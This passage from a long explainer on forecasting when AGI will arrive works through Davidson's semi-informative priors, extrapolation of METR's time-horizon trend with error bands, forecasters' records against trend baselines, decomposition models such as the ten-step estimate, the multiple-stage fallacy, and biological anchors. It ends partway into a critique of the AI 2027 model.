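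Moving the start date changes the forecast less than one might expect. With *f* at 1/300, starting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain's became affordable, raises the 2021 forecast from 4.2 to 4.8 percent. Starting in 1650, when philosophers were first trying to represent reasoning in symbols, lowers it to 2.3 percent. Starting in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since then, lowers it to 0.2 percent, but this counts all years equally, although a Bronze Age year contained far less invention than a modern one. Davidson weighted each year by world population, by economic growth and by technological progress. The period from 5000 BC to 1956 then counts as between 139 and 220 modern years, and the forecast is about 3 percent.

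Changing the definition of a trial matters more. A calendar year counts as one trial whether a hundred people are working on AI or a hundred thousand. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. To convert his 1/300 into these units, he assumed that a typical research field grows 4.3 percent a year, the average for US research from 1930 to 2014. AI has grown about 11 percent a year, judging by its published papers.

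At that rate, one year of AI research contains as many trials as about two and a half years in a typical field. The 64 failures become 159 and the 16 remaining years become 40 trials, so the formula gives 40 ÷ (300 + 159 + 40 − 1), or 8 percent. The additional failures lower the forecast, but the additional future trials raise it by more.

His third definition uses compute, the amount of calculation used to train an AI system, and counts every 1 percent increase in the largest amount used so far. Compute has grown faster than the number of researchers because chips keep getting cheaper and companies keep spending more. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost about $4.6 million. Davidson tried a cautious estimate of $100 million and an aggressive one of $100 billion for the largest training run by 2036, and assumed that the price of compute would fall a hundredfold.

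He also needed a way to convert between research and compute. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for an image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years, during which total research on AI roughly doubled. From this he estimated that one doubling of research is worth about five doublings of compute. That gives a 7 percent chance by 2036 with cautious spending and 13 percent with aggressive spending. He averaged these with higher figures from comparisons with the computation in a human lifetime and in all of evolution. The table shows his forecasts for 2036, made at the end of 2020.

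| What counts as a trial | Low *f* | Central *f* | High *f* | High *f*, late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

For his overall forecast, he gave each definition a starting weight of 30 percent and gave the remaining 10 percent to AGI being impossible. He then shifted weight towards the versions that made the long failure to build AGI least surprising. This gave an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. The 2036 figure fell to 1 percent with pessimistic choices throughout and rose to 18 percent with optimistic ones. He admits that he set the weights by intuition.

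### Which past events resemble AGI?

The figure of 1/300 depends on which past events count as similar to AGI. Davidson finds one reference class most informative, ambitious technologies that a serious research field is explicitly trying to build. *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, a supplement to the report, lists some successes. Nobody had managed controlled powered flight before 1900, and by 1969 there were jumbo jets and people on the Moon. In 1930 physicists didn't know about the strong nuclear force, and by 1951 they had built a nuclear power plant. The examples took 78 years on average, which suggests an *f* between 1/100 and 1/50.

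He settles on a lower figure, mainly because he picked the examples knowing that they had succeeded. The list leaves out fields that pursued a goal and never reached it, so he divides by three to allow for them. AGI may also be harder than anything on the list, particularly if it takes thousands of separate systems to cover all human work. An *f* of 1/300 implies a 25 percent chance of success in the first century of trying, which he says feels roughly right.

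The 78-year figure is less reliable than it looks, because someone had to decide when each project was finished. The supplement measures solar power from the first panel in 1881 to 2017, when solar supplied 2.6 percent of the world's electricity, a level that nobody had set as the goal in 1881.

A forecaster who cares more about AGI's effects than about who is trying to build it might use technologies that transformed work and society as the reference class. Davidson assumes that two such transformations have occurred, and that the chance of another in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. These assumptions limit *f* to about 1/130, because AGI can't be more likely than a transformation of any kind.

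But the same sort of history can support a much more dramatic forecast. *The next technological revolution could come this century*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a simple model in which the wait between revolutions shrinks by the same factor each time. On that pattern, the next one could come very soon. The post advises against giving this forecast much weight. With so few past revolutions, almost any pattern would fit.

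Mathematical conjectures are the reference class with the best data. AI Impacts found that a notable unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in the next year. Davidson considers this class the least informative, because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. However, the classes most like AGI have hardly any reliable data.

### Objections to the method

The choice of reference class matters because the forecast depends heavily on *f*. If we count in calendar years from 1956, an *f* of 1/50 gives a 12 percent chance by 2036, 1/1000 gives 1.5 percent and 1/3000 gives 0.5 percent. Davidson agrees that *f* influences the forecast more than any other input and that choosing it takes "highly subjective" judgment.

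A reader commenting on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, a copy of Epoch AI's explainer on LessWrong, called the method useless, arguing that AI research has no clear "first trial" and that no sensible probability could be assigned to one. The report has a fair answer to the first objection. The formula doesn't require research to come in separate attempts, because it can be treated as a probability distribution over the total effort AGI will take. Davidson argues that other reasonable distributions, including ones in which AGI needs several separate breakthroughs, would change the result by less than a factor of two. But the forecaster still has to estimate how much effort to expect, and the formula doesn't provide that estimate.

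The formula also doesn't account for how the milestone is defined, so it gives the same date for Metaculus's checklist as for LEAP's definition unless the forecaster changes *f* by hand. In principle it could even give a date for turning lead into gold. Davidson replies that for alchemy he would use an earlier start date, a lower *f* and a much higher chance that the goal is impossible, and would count very few people as working on it. These adjustments are sensible, but they depend on knowledge of chemistry that the formula doesn't include.

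Sempere raised the possibility of double counting. We think of AGI as highly ambitious partly because 65 years of work haven't produced it. If that impression lowers *f*, and the formula then lowers the forecast again for the same 65 years, the failure counts twice. Davidson answered that automating nearly all human labour would have seemed ambitious in 1956 too, but he conceded that hindsight may have made his range for *f* too conservative.

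The method is more convincing as a check on the common argument that AGI must be far off because people have failed to build it for so long. Even with a start date of 5000 BC, Laplace's rule gave a 5 to 7 percent chance of AGI in the sixteen years to 2036, once the ancient years were scaled down. Anyone who gave a much lower probability in 2021 needed some other reason, such as a belief that AGI was always going to take many centuries.

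### What progress since 2021 should change

The most serious objection is that the formula doesn't use any evidence about what AI can do. It would have given the same answer in 2021 whether the best systems could barely play draughts or could already do half of all office work. Davidson left this evidence out deliberately. He offers the result as a starting point to combine with other evidence, and says that the more someone trusts that evidence, the less they should rely on his figures. For example, nobody would use such a prior to predict the number of transistors on a chip, because engineers can measure how fast that number is growing.

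In 2021 Davidson thought the state of AI was a reason to lower the forecast for the next few years, because systems were nowhere near being able to run a company, write a novel or do scientific research. Ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 cut his central forecast for AGI by 2036 from 8.0 to 4.6 percent. His reason for lowering the forecast is weaker now that an AI has won the Metaculus Cup against human forecasters.

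A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to work out how much the forecast should rise. The forecaster lists the possibilities, multiplies the prior probability of each by how likely the evidence would be if that possibility were true, and rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. At the end of 2026, with *f* at 1/300 and years as trials, the prior gives about a 3 percent chance that AGI arrives by 2036, 7 percent that it arrives in the following thirty years, and 90 percent that it comes later or never. Suppose that the progress of the past six years was equally likely in the first two cases and less likely in the third. The table shows the effect for several ratios between these two likelihoods, chosen for illustration.

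| How many times likelier the progress was if AGI arrives by 2066 | AGI by 2036 | AGI in 2037–2066 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no update) | 3% | 7% | 90% |
| 10 | 14% | 38% | 48% |
| 20 | 18% | 50% | 32% |
| 100 | 25% | 67% | 8% |

A ratio of ten or twenty seems modest. Under this prior, if AGI doesn't arrive by 2066, there is an even chance that it will take more than another four hundred years. It would be strange for AI to be beating people in forecasting contests four centuries before AGI. But a contest produces a clear score, and much of the work in Davidson's definition of AGI has no such test, so success in contests may be weaker evidence that AI can soon do that work than it seems.

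With those ratios, the chance of AGI by 2066 rises from 10 percent to between 52 and 68 percent. LEAP's experts, using an easier definition, gave about 60 percent by 2065. The agreement is only weak evidence for either estimate, because the ratios are guesses and the experts had seen the same progress.

The chance of AGI by 2036 responds much less to the ratio. It can't exceed 27 percent, however large the ratio, because the prior puts only 27 percent of its probability for the next forty years into the first ten. Evidence that AGI is decades away instead of centuries doesn't show which decade it will arrive in. To justify a higher figure for 2036, a forecaster would need evidence that helps distinguish AGI in ten years from AGI in thirty. The most likely source is the measured rate at which AI's abilities are growing.

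## Extrapolating measured trends in AI capability

When researchers have measured a quantity for several years and it keeps changing, a forecaster can start from its past rate of change. The two simplest forecasts require no knowledge of AI and take a minute to calculate. The no-change baseline is the quantity's latest value, and the trend baseline is the value it would reach if it kept growing at its past rate. A forecaster who can't beat the better of these baselines over many questions adds no predictive value.

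### From one hour to 27 hours

One of the most closely watched trends in AI comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. It measures the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do software tasks and times them. It then gives each model several attempts at every task and fits a curve to show how success falls as tasks get longer:

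P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon. METR also publishes an 80 percent horizon, which is much shorter. If *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 0.6, the model reaches 80 percent only on tasks of up to about 1.2 hours. The horizon measures task difficulty by how long a person takes, not how long the AI works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

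In March 2025, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure and put one of the best models of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about 50 minutes. They found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster in 2024. To extrapolate, a forecaster multiplies the starting value by two for every doubling time that passes:

horizon after *m* months = starting horizon × 2^(*m* ÷ doubling time)

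Twenty months later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. Extrapolating from one hour at the six-year trend's doubling time of seven months would have given about 7 hours, just over a quarter of the reported maximum. The faster recent doubling time of four months would have given 32 hours, which is close to the reported maximum, and the no-change baseline would have given one hour.

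The comparison isn't exact, because METR had replaced many of its tasks with longer and harder ones by November. Going from one hour to 27 in twenty months implies a doubling time of 4.2 months, but METR estimates 3.6. A rate fitted to many models can differ from one calculated from two measurements, especially when the measurements come from different tests.

### Error bands and fitting windows

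An extrapolated number needs a range around it. Suppose a forecaster in November 2025 wanted to predict the horizon a year ahead. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5, released that month, a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. It also gives a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, with an interval from 107 to 161. At 131 days per doubling, the horizon doubles about 2.8 times in a year, so the central forecast is 37 hours.

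The errors are easiest to combine in doublings. The starting value could be about 0.9 doublings too high or 1.2 too low. The growth over a year could be about 0.5 doublings less than expected or 0.6 more. If the two errors are independent, the forecaster squares them, adds the squares and takes the square root, which gives about 1.0 doublings down and 1.3 up. The resulting band runs from about 18 to 94 hours, which includes the 27 hours METR reported a year later.

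The error in the starting value stays constant, but the error in the growth rate builds up every year and is the larger of the two by the third. The band also doesn't account for a change in the trend. A rough way to allow for this is to extrapolate from several past dates, see how far off each forecast would have been, and widen the band to match. The seven-month trend from March 2025 was off by 1.9 doublings in twenty months, a larger error than the band above allows for in a year.

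The choice of fitting window, the years included in the fit, can affect the forecast as much as all the uncertainty covered by the band. The table extrapolates from the same 320 minutes using METR's three estimates of the doubling time.

| Models included in the fit | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
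| Since 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours |

A long window averages out unusually strong or weak releases but dilutes any recent change, while a short window picks up the change but relies on only a handful of models. Here the shortest window did worst, though someone who had just seen the seven-month trend fail would naturally have chosen it. A forecaster with no strong reason to prefer one window can give each some weight, which produces a wider range that better reflects the uncertainty.

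For METR's time horizon trend, errors in the level affect a forecast date less than errors in the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at METR's current rate. By contrast, going from a horizon of 27 hours to a working month of 160 hours takes 9 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and 18 months if it doubles every seven.

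### How forecasters did against the trends

In the 2025 AI Digest survey, 421 people forecast what several measures of AI would be at the end of that year. Most were AI Digest followers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table gives the results from Epoch AI's analysis. OpenAI's o3 model raised two of the starting values soon after the survey opened.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Outcome |
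|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; experts score 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
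| Americans naming technology as the top US problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was much more accurate than the no-change baseline on four of the five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified it was only slightly better, missing by 7 points where the baseline, o3's score, missed by 9. On public concern, the no-change baseline was far more accurate than the median forecast. Newspapers covered AI heavily, but the share of Americans who considered technology the country's main problem hardly changed.

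The revenue forecast failed for a different reason. Many people who explained their answers had extrapolated growth of two to three times a year. The starting figure was also out of date, and the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Tripling that total would still have given only $19.2 billion, but revenue grew 4.8-fold.

Some forecasters also gave ranges that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. Between 70 and 87 percent of the benchmark ranges contained it, but only 58 percent of the revenue ranges did, so the forecasters were overconfident about revenue, the quantity they understood least. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as well as those who expected such machines later. A year of accurate benchmark forecasts is therefore weak evidence about whose timeline is right.

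The LEAP panel faced a similar test in spring 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked it to predict the longest 80 percent time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. Extrapolating from the record with a seven-month doubling time also gives 3.4 hours, while a four-month doubling time gives 6.4.

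On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months from there, it would reach 6.7 hours by the end of December, almost twice what the experts predicted. The record jumps when a company releases a strong model, so a forecast for a fixed date depends partly on release schedules. However, a jump this early in the year suggests that the experts relied on a growth rate that was already too slow.

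The panel's longer forecast is harder to reconcile with any trend. The median expert gave an even chance that the 80 percent horizon would reach 8 hours by 2030, compared with 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Getting from 3.4 hours to 8 takes only 1.2 doublings, or less than nine months at the slow historical rate. The experts' two medians imply that each doubling after 2026 would take more than two years. Some experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, but others probably answered each question without working out the growth rate their answers implied.

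Forecasters can also overreact to a jump. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, METR's Ajeya Cotra describes revising a forecast within weeks. Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, predicted in January 2026 that the 50 percent horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60 percent chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. In February METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and she raised her forecast to over 100 hours. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is much closer to her first forecast, although it comes from harder tasks than the ones she had in mind.

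### What breaks a trend

A benchmark score can't pass 100 percent, but if a model scores 80 percent and gains 15 points a year, a straight-line forecast exceeds that limit after 16 months. Forecasters can avoid this by extrapolating the odds of success, which are four to one at 80 percent. If those odds double each year, the score rises to 89 percent after one year and 94 percent after two, and never reaches 100. The real ceiling may be lower, because some benchmark questions contain mistakes. Several people in the AI Digest survey expected SWE-bench scores to level off near 90 percent, but the scores stopped at 81 percent, and it remains unclear why.

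METR's test has no maximum score, but it can run out of hard tasks. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, so METR could say only that the model's time horizon was probably between 5 and 66 hours. By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks are expensive to make because someone has to do them first. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, having two specialists complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

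Analysts' small decisions also matter more near the top of the range. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to 9 if the analyst counts every task under 15 minutes as a success. Removing the failures on short tasks lowers the estimate because the fitted curve can then drop more steeply.

Changing the test can alter a trend even if the models stay the same. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. OSWorld's organisers replaced or edited most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the year the AI Digest forecasters were trying to predict. A question that relies on a benchmark should therefore specify which version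 counts.

The most dramatic recent break was a change in the speed of progress. In pretraining, the stage before a language model learns to follow instructions or solve problems, a company trains it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Researchers measure the model's prediction error as a loss, so lower is better. They take minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average over text it hasn't seen. A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token about a 37 percent chance, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47 percent.

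In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results when OpenAI gave it open mathematics problems. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the published losses, excluding OpenAI's internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

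OpenAI expects further new abilities at a loss of around 0.70. Getting there from 0.76 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. Which rate to use depends on why the loss began falling faster. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to AI helping with the work. The commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the delayed improvements all at once. If so, the pace should slow once the company has caught up, but it could hold or increase if AI's own contribution is growing. Less than a year of data is not enough to tell which is happening.

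Part of the change might also come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a worry that the figures don't correct for a change in how the models split text into tokens, though he doubts the overall shape is an artefact. He also notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Over much of that period, METR's time horizon rose about sixtyfold, from under 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 3.6 hours for GPT-5.

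The two measures moved so differently because the gains in those years came mostly from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises problems and learns from its successful attempts. Anthropic's chief scientist points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that pretraining loss doesn't depend on that stage. A forecaster who had watched only the loss would have concluded in 2025 that AI had nearly stopped improving.

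### Exponential growth or something faster

A quantity grows exponentially if its doubling time stays the same. On data up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted the time horizon much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, whose doubling time keeps shrinking. The shorter doubling times since then could mean that growth is now faster than exponential, or that it switched once to a faster exponential. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year (a doubling every 3.6 months) and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, when companies could no longer expand reinforcement learning so quickly. In November, METR's estimate of the doubling time is still 3.6 months.

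The evidence from other tests is mixed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. It finds no speed-up on WeirdML V2, which gives models no outside tools, but there was too little early data to rule one out.

Inside Anthropic, METR estimated that scores on a broad index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026). METR attributed most of this to the use of AI in research. If better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI, the doubling time could keep shrinking. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses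 that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check METR's reasoning.

Cotra gives another reason to expect faster growth. A project that would take one person a year is mostly a collection of shorter tasks, whereas debugging a single program is hard to split among several people. An AI that can reliably do two weeks of work might therefore manage much longer projects by dividing them up, in which case its measured horizon would rise sharply. She doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a project well requires understanding the whole project.

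The argument also depends on the unit of measurement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model's time horizon could rise quickly from 3 minutes to 30 without its ability improving unusually fast. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI has units that always represent the same amount of ability, as degrees do for temperature, so it makes sense to say that the time horizon is growing exponentially but not that AI's ability is.

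For dates in the next few years, the current doubling time may matter more than the shape of the curve. Suppose the horizon is 27 hours and the next doubling takes four months. If every doubling takes the same time, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in 25 months. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, it takes 19 months. With a constant seven-month doubling time, it takes 43 months. The shape matters much more for later dates, because under the shrinking pattern the horizon would become infinite after 40 months. That can't happen to a real quantity, so a forecaster who uses such a curve has to decide where it stops applying.

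### From a benchmark to a milestone in the world

To turn a forecast of the time horizon into a forecast of a milestone, forecasters must also assume what horizon the milestone requires. Several timeline models, including the AI Futures Project's, use the horizon as one input in this way. METR warns that an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a day of anyone's job. Its tasks are mainly about software, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people it times are new to the project, much like freelancers on their first day. An experienced employee might finish the same work far sooner.

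METR's November tests included tasks that need more judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

Data from inside AI companies shows how large the gap between benchmarks and real work can be. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on 46 percent of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. On METR's tasks, the best public models succeed half the time at lengths of up to 27 hours. The gap is larger at 80 percent success. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates an 80 percent horizon of about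 16 minutes for real work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and says that extrapolating from benchmarks gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long.

If the gap stayed at thirty-three-fold, it would only delay the milestone by about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's current rate. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because the 80 percent horizon at OpenAI rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied. OpenAI's figures for longer tasks are less discouraging. In March its agents succeeded on 23 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they were doing better than that on tasks twice as long, so the horizon at that success rate had more than doubled in seven months. Both patterns can be true if agents are getting better at long tasks but still fail too many short ones for the 80 percent horizon to rise quickly.

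The choice between them depends on the milestone. A company that can check the agents' work and retry failures may care most about the longer tasks. One that wants to leave the agents unsupervised needs a success rate well above 80 percent. For the automated coder, OpenAI has a more direct measure: it asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 percent of their team's staff. The milestone requires a company to prefer losing all its human software engineers to losing its agents. If OpenAI repeats the question every few months, forecasters will have a trend in a measure much closer to the event they are trying to date.

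## Breaking a date into steps and quantities

The parts of a question are sometimes easier to forecast than the whole. It is hard to say when AI will take over software engineering, but a forecaster can find data on how fast computing power is growing or how much AI already helps programmers. Decomposition means forecasting the parts separately and combining the answers by a stated rule. If an event requires several things to happen by a deadline, the forecaster multiplies their probabilities. If it happens when some quantity reaches a certain level, the forecaster estimates that level and the growth rate, then calculates the date.

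### Ten steps to transformative AGI

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) reaches its estimate by multiplying ten probabilities. It was an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between 10 and 45 percent. The contest defined AGI as AI that can quickly and affordably learn to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean AI that companies already use on a large scale, so automating every driving job wouldn't be enough. Each probability in the table assumes all the earlier steps have happened.

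| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
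| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for example by advising one | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression doesn't | 95% | 0.40% |

The cost of running AGI lowers the total most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, and gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would need between one ten-thousandth of that and 10,000 times that. They thought 2023 hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain, and expected it to improve at most a hundredfold in 15 years.

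The contest's demanding definition explains little of the gap between their answer and the judges'. Many other forecasts assume that nothing slows AI down. Leaving out the five derailments, as those forecasts do, gives a product of 1.1 percent. LEAP's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, so a forecaster using it could also leave out the robots, but the product would still be only 1.8 percent.

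### The multiple-stage fallacy

If an event requires ten steps and each has a 60 percent chance, the chance that all ten happen is 0.6 percent. If each has a 90 percent chance, the product is 35 percent. Raising one step from 60 to 90 percent increases the product by half, but raising all ten increases it nearly sixtyfold. A forecaster who is slightly too cautious about every step will therefore be much too cautious about the result. Forecasters commit the multiple-stage fallacy when they split an event into many steps, give each a reasonable-sounding probability, and trust the tiny product because the multiplication is correct.

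The most common cause is judging each step on its own. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI progress is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, each of ten steps has a 95 percent chance of success, and if it is hard, each has a 25 percent chance. Her probability for any single step is 60 percent, and multiplying ten of those gives 0.6 percent. But if progress is easy, the chance that all ten steps succeed is 60 percent, and she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it is easy, so her overall figure should be about 30 percent. Multiplying gives the same answer if she updates each step's probability on the success of the earlier steps. Success at the first step makes it more likely that progress is easy, so the second step has an 80 percent chance, the third 90 percent and the fourth 94 percent.

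A chain of steps can also leave out other ways of reaching the goal. If one method of making AGI learn quickly has a 40 percent chance of working, and a second has a 50 percent chance if the first fails, the chance for that step is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70 percent. And people hesitate to give extreme probabilities. If ten steps each have a 98 percent chance, the chance that all of them happen is 82 percent, but a forecaster who never goes above 90 percent for any step will get at most 35 percent.

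Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected these objections. They concede that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low answer. To the objection that they left out some routes to AGI, they reply that their steps are generic and don't depend on any particular algorithm. Their one firm assumption is that AGI will run on transistors made in expensive factories, which is hard to dispute for 2043. To the objection that they didn't condition each step on the earlier ones, they reply that they gave chips and power much better odds than they would have if they hadn't assumed the earlier steps succeeded. They also raised the odds of regulation and war, because a government that sees AGI coming has more reason to act.

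The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't address the reluctance to give extreme probabilities. None of the ten figures is above 95 percent. To reach 10 percent, the lowest of the judges' estimates, the steps would need to average about 79 percent, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider unreasonably high. They also admit that 0.4 percent is far below what they would have guessed without the calculation. When the product of the steps differs that much from a direct judgment, the forecaster has to decide which one to correct. Asking which of the steps she would bet on at the stated odds might help.

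The method also covers only one deadline. To get a full timeline forecast, someone would have to estimate all ten probabilities again for 2035, 2050 and any other year of interest.

### Calculating a date from computing power

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report of 2020 calculated a date instead. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blog post from February 2026, explains the method. Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 arithmetic operations. Cotra estimated how many operations training AGI would take, using several comparisons with biology, such as the computing capacity of the human brain, and averaged the results with weights. She then estimated how fast effective compute was growing. Effective compute is the amount of computation available for training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms that let each operation achieve more. The date follows from a division:

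years to wait = factors of ten still needed ÷ factors of ten gained per year

Suppose AGI needs 10^33 operations, which is ten tenfold increases over GPT-3. Counting from 2020, the wait is 30 years if effective compute grows tenfold every three years, and 20 years if it grows tenfold every two.

Cotra's central date was in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten credits her with correctly predicting that computing power would drive progress, but considers the date about twenty years too late. By 2022 Cotra had moved her forecast to 2040. Davidson's 2023 version of the model allowed for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. As the example above shows, a forecaster can identify the right quantity and still miss the date by a decade or more because of a modest error in its growth rate.

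The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 gave a rare chance to compare a calculated forecast with a direct one. Hadshar reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute replaced some of the inputs to Cotra's model with superforecasters' predictions, the model gave about a 3 percent chance that enough computing power for transformative AI would be attainable by 2030, 20 percent by 2050 and 61 percent by 2100. Cotra's own inputs had given 8, 46 and 78 percent. For 2070, the model gave about 35 percent using predictions from some thirty superforecasters who also answered a survey after the tournament. The survey asked 78 superforecasters, including those thirty, for a direct forecast of transformative AI by 2070, and their median answer was 3.8 percent.

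Much of this ninefold gap may come from the definitions. Cotra defines transformative AI as software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and the model estimates only when the computing power will be attainable. The survey question was about a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15 percent. The institute also kept Cotra's estimate of how much computation AGI requires, which the superforecasters may not have accepted.

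The direct answers are not a reliable standard either. The survey did not reward accuracy, and the superforecasters' median for the same kind of economic growth by 2100 was 3 percent, lower than their figure for 2070 despite the thirty extra years. About 26 percent of them gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, but 38 percent agreed that it would arrive within 50 years, a deadline only two years later. The comparison is still useful because a superforecaster who sees 35 percent beside her own 3.8 percent can look for the assumption she rejects.

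### The curve in the AI 2027 model

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* included a model for forecasting when a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder, would arrive. One version of the model started from METR's 80 percent time horizon, which was then 15 minutes, and extrapolated it to the horizon such a coder would need. The forecasters put a large share of their probability on a curve in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

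titotal, who is a computational physicist, published a long critique of the model in 2025 and objected strongly to this curve. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months.

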